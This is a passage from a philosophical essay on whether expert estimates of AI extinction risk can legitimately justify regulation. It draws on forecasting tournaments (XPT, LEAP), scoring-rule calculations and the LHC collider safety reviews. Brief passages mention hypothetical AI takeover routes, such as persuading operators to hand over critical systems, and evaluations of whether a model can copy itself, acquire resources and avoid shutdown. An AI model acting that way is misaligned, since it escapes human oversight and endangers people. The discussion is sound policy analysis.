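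The legitimacy argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to both sides. One reader's comment below the essay asks whether uncertainty doesn't apply in both directions too. The authors say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider likely to increase existential risk, but reasonable people can reject that controversial belief as well. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof is asymmetric because people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates, and they treat the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk as out of scope. I think the asymmetry has some force against a ban and much less against the people who would bear the risk if there were no rule, for the reason that Lister gave about defaults. Their positive proposal, policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, resembles Kappel's holiday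 in Italy. It may well support light rules, but it cannot support a halt to training, which is justified only if the danger is real.

### Objecting to the number and objecting to the procedure

None of this yet shows that the dissenting developer can defeat the rule. Suppose a panel publishes its procedure in advance, follows it, and reports a five per cent chance of catastrophe. She can complain about the output, saying that five per cent is absurd, or about the inputs, for instance that the panel relied on a faulty study or never defined catastrophe. She can also complain that the method of turning evidence into a number doesn't work, whatever the evidence, or that the assessors, or whoever picked them, are biased.

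People already draw these distinctions about trials. A defendant's friends may say that he didn't do it, that a witness lied, that the judge allowed no cross-examination, or that the prosecutor packed the jury. Appeal courts take complaints about witnesses, rules and jurors seriously, but they mostly defer to the jury's view of the facts.

American courts treat scientific findings in a similar way. Legal Planet (2025) describes a case in which cattlemen used a peer-reviewed article to challenge a federal wildlife agency's classification of a subspecies. The agency spent a year reviewing the evidence, took public comment, and kept its original conclusion, partly because another peer-reviewed article criticised the one the cattlemen had used. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the decision as "reasonable, reasonably supported, and adequately explained". The judges asked whether the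 agency had answered the challenge properly, and left it to the agency to decide which evidence was best. The cattlemen could still think the classification was wrong. The case is only a partial model for AI, because the agency was applying a stated definition that scientists know how to use, and because a court's ruling settles only what is lawful, which is less than Estlund wants.

*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2020) discusses the difference between sharing a reason and sharing the standards by which people judge reasons. Two people who agree on what counts as good evidence can each see that the other's conclusion is justified by those standards for the person who holds it, without adopting it themselves. A developer who objects only to the panel's output is in this position. She shares the panel's standards, so she can see that its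 conclusion is justified for the panel even though she rejects it. If she objects to the method, she rejects the standards, and a defence of the procedure must answer her.

Someone can therefore reject the probability without having a qualified objection to the procedure. But an objection to the probability easily becomes an objection to the procedure, even when everyone involved is rational.

In an invented example, a developer is 90 per cent sure that the risk is low. She thinks a sound panel would get the answer right nine times in ten, and a biased panel would report a high risk nine times in ten whatever the truth. She starts with even odds on which kind of panel this is. The panel reports a high risk. By her estimate, a sound panel had only an 18 per cent chance of reporting this (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), against 90 per cent for a biased one, so she should now be about 83 per cent sure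 that the panel is biased. Her opponent, who starts out 90 per cent sure that the risk is high and agrees with her about everything else, should be about 52 per cent sure that it is biased. After reasoning in the same way from the same report, they disagree about the assessors as well as the risk. This is how Kappel's groups come to disagree about who the experts are.

Her suspicion is rational, but it shouldn't count as an objection that can defeat the rule, because its only support is her opinion of the number. If it counted, anyone could veto any procedure whose result they disagreed with, and the jailer could free any prisoner he felt sure was innocent on the ground that only a bad jury would have convicted. A reasonable test is whether she would still press the objection if the panel had reported 0.05 per cent. A complaint that one company paid all the members should pass this test,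 but a complaint that the panel must be biased because of its result would not. It's fine if a surprising result prompted her to look for a flaw, as long as people who weren't surprised can also recognize the flaw.

Several complaints about AI forecasts do well on this test. One, from another comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, concerns the inputs. Forecasters of asteroid impacts can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because without human action there is no AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. Two panellists who both say five per cent may therefore have assumed very different amounts of safety work. That complaint is fair whatever figure they report, and a panel could fix the problem by stating the assumption.

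The inputs also contain value judgements. In *Science and Politics in Public Health Regulation*, Samuel Bagenstos argues that even supposedly pure scientific decisions invariably involve them. He thinks a legislature can serve democratic goals by delegating such decisions to scientists, though he warns that specialised agencies tend to grow distant from ordinary citizens. A developer who objects to the panel's definition of catastrophe may therefore have a value objection, which is the kind Estlund designed his requirement to address.

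The objection to the method is the most serious. If no inductive, deductive or subjective estimate deserves trust, an estimate of 0.05 per cent deserves no more trust than one of 5 per cent, so nobody can use the objection to show that AI is safe. It damages any procedure whose verdict is a probability of extinction, but does much less damage to one that reports something people can check, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. The two authors favour forecasts of nearer milestones, and they want every forecast to come with a clear account of its process and evidence. They also say that their claim is an empirical one about present estimates, which could in theory change.

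Their complaint about the assessors is less even-handed. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, so the estimates probably run high. This is plausible and doesn't depend on any particular estimate, so it counts as an objection to how a panel chooses its members. But selection can also push estimates down, since employees of a company that sells AI have an obvious reason to find the risk small. Because they put underestimation out of scope, they can't show which way the overall bias runs, and anyone who builds a panel has to worry about both directions.

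### When repeated disagreement counts against the method

A developer who thinks one verdict is wrong has little evidence to show others. Ten such verdicts often don't give her more. If the same panel issues the same figure every year from the same evidence, she is repeating one disagreement. Even ten separate disagreements show only that she and the panel differ, and a neutral observer can't tell from this which of them is unreliable. People came to distrust some kinds of forensic evidence because DNA tests later cleared convicted prisoners, and those tests didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original verdicts.

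That check will never be available for extinction, but it can be for smaller events. Suppose the panel also estimates a 20 per cent chance each year that an AI-enabled attack will shut down a national power grid for a day, and the developer estimates one per cent. Ten years without such an attack would have a probability of about 0.11 on the panel's estimate (0.8 to the power of ten) and about 0.90 on the developer's, so that record would favour her by roughly eight to one. An attack within three years would favour the panel by about sixteen to one. Either result would give people who started on the other side a reason to reconsider that they can recognise as one.

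A method can also look bad when there are no outcomes to check its estimates against. One sign is that a panel never changes its estimate, whatever evidence comes in, though the same behavior would also count against a critic. Part of being a reasonable believer, in Kappel's sketch, is responding to evidence, either by changing one's mind or by rebutting it. Another sign is that the errors all harm the same people. If the known mistakes always harm developers who release open models, those developers have the same complaint as the minority in Monaghan's court example.

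The grid attack tests the extinction estimate only if both sides agree beforehand that it bears on the risk of extinction. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million and thinks such an attack very unlikely might say that it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Someone at ten per cent who already expects the attack might move only to 10.2 per cent. Events can then count against what each of them has said. If the developer says that no event short of catastrophe would change her estimate, or the panel says the same about its own, further verdicts will not strengthen either side's case.

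## A forecasting tournament on extinction risk that left its participants divided

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which paid a large group of people to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and to persuade one another. The group included AI specialists, many of whom took the danger from AI seriously, and skilled forecasters who mostly did not. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the tournament's estimates as a basis for policy, but they call it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind up to then. If a careful, open process can give both sides an estimate they accept, the tournament had a good chance of doing so.

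### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts in fields that bear on existential risk, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The tournament's 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

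*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

The prizes rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This was meant to keep eloquence alone from winning prizes, since an argument that persuaded people of something false would make their forecasts worse. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, explains that the design was based on the hope that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on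 good estimates.

A tournament held in 2022 can't promptly reward forecasters for accuracy about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. In one version, called reciprocal scoring, a forecaster gives her own estimate and also guesses the median estimate of another group, and the organisers reward her for guessing close to it. If the others are careful people with the same evidence, and she can't foresee their mistakes, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to think hard about the question itself.

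Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of COVID-19 policies, but point out that it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to predict each other. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI extinction. An expert who believes the risk is 3 per cent, and who knows that superforecasters are sceptical, should guess a much lower figure for them, and she can collect the reward without changing her mind. In any later tournament she could look up the medians from this one. The organisers also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, so the method did detect a real error, but one about opinions rather than about the risk itself.

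### Three per cent and 0.38 per cent

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter said 12 per cent or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or more. The bottom quarter's figures were too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph.

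The two medians differ by a factor of about eight. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts spans a factor of 48, so a regulator who trusted only the AI experts would still have to choose among them. The organisers reported that discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation. For example, AI might persuade the people who run critical systems to hand them over, or lower the Earth's temperature because computers run faster in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave people alone. They conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge. This seems a fair description of the evidence behind both medians.

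The answers may also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes an experiment from the tournament report. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal suspects that people anchor on whatever range a question brings to mind. The examples may have lowered the second answer, but the percentage format may have raised the first, since people rarely express anything as 0.0001 per cent.

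Trained forecasters may be much steadier than the public, so the result doesn't show that the tournament's medians would shift this much. But it does support an objection to the method that someone could raise whichever figure they favoured. Dropping the 1-in-X question because its answers look absurdly low would mean judging the method by the answers it produces.

### The search for questions that would settle it

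The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people, recruited because they disagreed about AI, were asked to work out together why. The concerned side consisted of experts, and the sceptical side mostly of superforecasters. Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups hardly moved, though the gap between them left plenty of room to. The researchers had picked people from the two ends of opinion, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided people are in general.

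The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their beliefs about the risk. The questions had to resolve by 2030. One was whether evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Each side estimated how likely this was and how much either outcome would change its estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much the two sides should expect the gap between them to narrow. For one of the best questions, the expected narrowing was about one percentage point out of a gap of twenty.

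The two sides agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence, as the last section recommended, and found that hardly any evidence due this decade would carry much weight. Each side could explain an early surprise without giving up its overall view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the follow-up traced many of the disagreements to worldview differences that go well beyond AI.

They were closer on the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics gave a median 30 per cent chance of severe harm from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group 40 per cent. The question covered large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, which makes agreement easier. Still, the similar estimates suggest that part of the dispute is about how soon things could go wrong and whether people would have time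 to adapt. A government deciding whether to halt a training run this year needs answers to those questions, on which the two groups still disagree.

### What "better than random" means for a probability

A jury does better than random, roughly, if it convicts the guilty more readily than the innocent, but judging probability forecasts requires a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 70 per cent scores about −0.36 if the event occurs, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Under both rules, a forecaster expects the best score if she reports the probability she believes.

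The simplest random forecast is 50 per cent every time, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, describes the scale to which the institute now converts Brier scores, where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50 per cent and perfect foresight earns 100. Beating that score is easy for rare events, though, since anyone who always says 1 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.0001 each time the event doesn't happen.

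A harder test compares the forecaster with a simple rule, such as quoting how often similar events have occurred or assuming that a trend will continue. This comes closer to what Estlund wants from a trial. Someone who repeats the same base rate for every event is like the weighted coin in Monaghan's imaginary court, because she can score well without telling one case from another. Another test is calibration, or whether about 5 per cent of the events a forecaster called 5 per cent likely happened. All of these tests need many events with known outcomes.

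There can be no such record for extinction. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, held vague experts accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford drily calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die.

Extinction forecasts would be hard to score even without the delay. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.00000025, so the lower forecast scores better. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to score them. Every score that anyone could calculate will therefore favour the lower estimate, whatever the real danger was, and someone who cared only about her score should forecast zero. Narayanan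 and Kapoor argue that scoring encourages forecasters to raise their estimates of rare events, since the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecast of zero for something that then happens. That is right for rare events that leave survivors, but after extinction nobody would be left to impose the penalty.

### How the first forecasts turned out

The organisers had hoped to use shorter-range questions to find out whose views on the long run deserved more trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they report on the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

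Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three standard tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, the experts gave probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that models reached, and the superforecasters gave 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. AI systems then performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6 per cent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Each of these results favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would exaggerate the evidence, since the results all reflect the same rapid progress.

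On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant differences, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but not the trend algorithm.

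For a regulator, the more important result is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The best short-run forecasters didn't lean towards a high or a low estimate, so their record is no reason to prefer 3 per cent to 0.38 per cent. With 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, and the next batch won't resolve until 2030.

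### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a much longer record wouldn't help. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent, even when the real chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that for F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better average score, each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

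Let G's floor be e = 0.01 and an event's true probability be p. F and G differ only when p is below e. On such an event, F's expected advantage under the Brier score is (e − p)². The average over all events is the integral of this from 0 to e, which is e³/3, or about 0.00000033. Under the logarithmic score, the expected advantage is p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)), and the same integral is about e²/4, or 0.000025.

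F's tiny advantage is hard to detect because luck also affects the scores. Under the logarithmic score her average is −1/2 and the average of her squared scores is 1/2, so the variance of one score is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Under the Brier score these averages are 1/6 and 1/15, so the variance is 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180, or about 0.039. G's variances are almost identical. If v is the variance and each makes N forecasts, the difference between their averages has variance 2v/N. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of the better average, her advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations of that difference, so N = 2v × 1.645² ÷ (advantage)².

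That comes to a little over two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a trillion for the Brier score is about right, but their estimate of a hundred million for the logarithmic score is about twenty times too low, and correcting it strengthens their point. They worked out only how N grows as the floor shrinks, which is as 1/e⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score, and left out the constants, which are about 22 and 2.

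Their assumption that F and G forecast different events matters far more. Much of the noise comes from chance differences between those events. If F and G forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99 per cent of events where p is above the floor, so this noise cancels. The variance of the difference on a single event falls to about e²/4 for the logarithmic score and e⁴/3 for the Brier score. N is then 1.645² times this variance, divided by the square of the advantage.

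| Scoring rule | F's average advantage | Forecasts needed, different events | Forecasts needed, same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.000025 | about 2.1 billion | about 108,000 |
| Brier | 0.00000033 | about 1.9 trillion | about 81,000 |

The figures in the last column are slightly too low because they rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inexact when few events happen. Of 108,000 shared events, only about 1,080 have a true probability below 1 per cent, and only about five of those will happen. A more careful calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000.

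An organiser could cut the 140,000 questions to about 1,400 by leaving out those on which F and G agree. On all the remaining questions, G's forecast is 1 per cent and F's is lower. G's forecasts imply that about 14 of these events will happen and F's imply about seven, which is a noticeable difference. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimation empirically undetectable, since a tournament designed for the purpose could detect it.

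The test would need well over a thousand independent questions about rare events, all with known outcomes. The XPT so far has 38 questions of any kind with known outcomes. Even with enough questions, the result would show only that G overestimates the probability of the kinds of rare events in the test, which raises Monaghan's difficulty again about what counts as the same procedure.

### The newest panel

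The institute has since moved from a single tournament to regular surveys. In summer 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI specialists, industry leaders, superforecasters and the public answer new questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

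In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. The last figure doesn't show a rise from the 3 per cent of 2022, which was for extinction, a narrower event, and came from a different panel. Some people at AI companies are far more worried. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

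The panel's forecasts of AI progress already look too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute itself remarks in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow. His ranking of experts and superforecasters fits the XPT's resolved questions. However, it concerns how fast AI improves, and people who agree about that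 can still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

Making questions scoreable has its own drawbacks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that one question asked panellists to predict what other panellists would judge, while the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the event itself. Even someone who reasons perfectly could give different answers to those two questions. The institute corrected the wording, defended its use of questions it can score, and said that its main findings still stood. Outsiders found the flaw because the institute had published its questions, and fixing it didn't require anyone to agree about AI.

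In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began asking AI models for forecasts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity as 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The institute takes the models' forecasts seriously because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that these skew towards the shortest horizons. Whatever the results, critics could also object that OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models and would be bound by a rule based on these forecasts.

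Narayanan now advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. But he and Kapoor reposted their essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they think today's extinction estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object to using these estimates in policymaking, but they don't accuse the people who collect them of bad faith.

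### The tournament as a jury

Estlund judges juries by their individual features, and several features of the XPT would meet his standard. It brought opposed groups together and had them explain their views, and pooling their forecasts improved accuracy on the questions where accuracy could be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor praise its transparency. For questions about the next few years, these features are decent evidence that the pooled forecast deserves more weight than one person's opinion.

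The tournament is much weaker evidence about extinction. Cross-examination works on a witness because the witness saw something, but nobody in the tournament had seen anything comparable, and months of argument mostly showed each side what the other already thought. The process may still have had some epistemic value on this question, but no one has been able to show that it did. The one test the organisers could run compared short-run accuracy with beliefs about the long run and found no clear relationship. A developer can therefore doubt that the procedure beats guessing about extinction without relying on her own estimate, and someone who thinks the tournament's estimates are far too low can doubt it for the same reason.

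The tournament was also not required to reach a verdict. A jury that can't agree is discharged under rules known beforehand, and the prosecutor may try again. But the XPT ended with a median of 3 per cent from one group and 0.38 per cent from the other, and no previously agreed rule for turning them into a single figure for use in law. A regulator who picked one afterwards would be choosing the answer herself, and the losing side could object to her choice without faulting the tournament.

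## The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

The forecasting tournament produced no verdict that a government could use, but the safety reviews of two particle colliders did. Some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. Panels of physicists reported that they would not, and the laboratories went ahead. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, first switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in September 2008. In both cases, the assessors came from the field that wanted the experiment. Some critics rejected the verdict, and others accepted it but objected to how the panels had reached it.

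### Who assessed the danger

In 1999 Brookhaven's director asked four American physicists to examine the fears. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the matter around it. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb ordinary atomic nuclei, and might continue until it had converted the whole planet. The physicists concluded that well-established physics firmly excludes all three scenarios.

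CERN commissioned two reviews. The first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos et al., 2003), came from a panel of six, only one of whom worked at CERN. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice et al., 2008), came from five physicists, four of them in CERN's Theory Division. Its argument about black holes relied on a long technical paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, and Mangano was also one of the five. Both reviews found no basis for any conceivable threat.

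The president of CERN's governing council then asked for an independent opinion. For the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel of five physicists read the review and the Giddings and Mangano paper and fully endorsed the conclusions. Gizmodo's *Could a Juiced Up Particle Accelerator Destroy the Earth?* describes the committee as 20 external scientists and adds that the executive committee of a division of the American Physical Society also endorsed the review. The reviewers were not CERN staff, but they belonged to the same profession, and a CERN committee reviewing CERN's safety case is only partly external.

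### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. If collisions at LHC energies could destroy a planet, cosmic rays should already have destroyed a great many. Ellis and colleagues calculate that the Earth has survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion. The LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors over its planned lifetime, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed.

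The reviewers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies onward at high speed and may pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head on, so a new object could come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

The reviewers gave several arguments that black holes made by the collider would not be dangerous. They expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nearly all physicists accept but no experiment has directly detected. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. So only a stable and neutral black hole could be dangerous. But a black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics as Hawking radiation,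 so it is hard to see how it could lose its charge without also evaporating. Finally, even neutral black holes would stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense. Any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars too, but astronomers observe old ones that have survived.

The strangelet argument has a less tidy history. Jaffe and colleagues had noted that cosmic rays have caused some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without turning it into strange matter. Three physicists associated with CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, replied that a strangelet made this way would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm. They argued instead that slow strangelets formed in space would end up inside stars and blow them up. Since astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years,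 they calculated that RHIC could have at most about two chances in a billion per year of causing a disaster. This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star. In their revised review, Jaffe and colleagues accept this and thank the physicist Adrian Kent and a W. Wagner, presumably the Walter Wagner who later sued to stop the LHC, for correspondence about it.

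Jaffe and colleagues replied that the assumptions needed to escape the cosmic-ray limits were very unlikely, that they did not make strangelets easier to produce, and that the theoretical case was enough without the limits. People assessing AI risk have no evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray limits, which draw on billions of years of natural collisions, because large AI models do not occur in nature.

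### Two critics of the process

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) thought that RHIC posed no risk if current physics is right, but he objected to how physicists had described their limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues put the risk over RHIC's ten-year life at no more than 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive and found that it allows for up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven review allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

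In the first version of that review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they deleted the phrase and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get them authorised again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version.

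De Rújula, who led the CERN panel that Kent was criticising, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population. The calculation isn't absurd, but someone could reasonably reject it as a complete guide, and physics can't settle whether they should. People who agree about the verdict can differ enormously about the threshold for acceptable risk.

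| Proposed limit on the yearly risk of destroying humanity | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 10⁻⁹ | The "asteroid test", which some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed: no more than the natural risk from a large asteroid |
| 10⁻¹² | Calogero: the asteroid risk, reduced by a further factor of up to ten thousand |
| Well below 10⁻¹⁵ | Kent: British limits on radiation from nuclear waste, scaled up to the world's population |
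| Well below 10⁻²² | Kent: the same, counting the lives of future generations |

In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, the physicist Calogero (2001) trusted the experts' unanimous view and was not seriously worried, but he criticized how they had worked. They were competent and acted in good faith, he wrote, but they seemed to be trying to reassure people, and several colleagues he spoke to cared more about public relations than about setting out the facts. The journal *Nature* had declined to publish the analysis by Dar and colleagues because it would not interest readers, and then ran a soothing commentary on the subject.

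Francesco Calogero proposed that a "blue" team assess the risk as objectively as it could while a "red" team tried in earnest to show that the experiment was dangerous. Each team would then respond to the other. He wanted people without a stake in the experiment to do this work, though he admitted that the best-informed experts are often the most eager to see the results. He also wanted it done before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling became unthinkable. CERN had already spent billions on the collider when it published its second review in June 2008, three months before switching it on.

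Kent also wanted people to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, because otherwise a favourable comparison looks like a defence of a decision already made. He thanks CERN for financial support in his acknowledgements, which shows how hard it is even for a critic to be independent.

CERN's later reviews addressed part of this. Most members of the 2003 panel came from outside CERN, and the 2008 review used a much better argument about black holes than its predecessors. But CERN's reviewers did not set a threshold or report the work of a red team, and the 2008 panel had more insiders than the one before it.

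### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

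The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance if it did. The probability that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens is then 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 0.000001001, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

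A one in a thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is not an unduly pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can exist only on planets that collisions have not destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, but RHIC had by then run for five years on the uncorrected argument. Their bound meets Calogero's limit but is far too high for Kent's.

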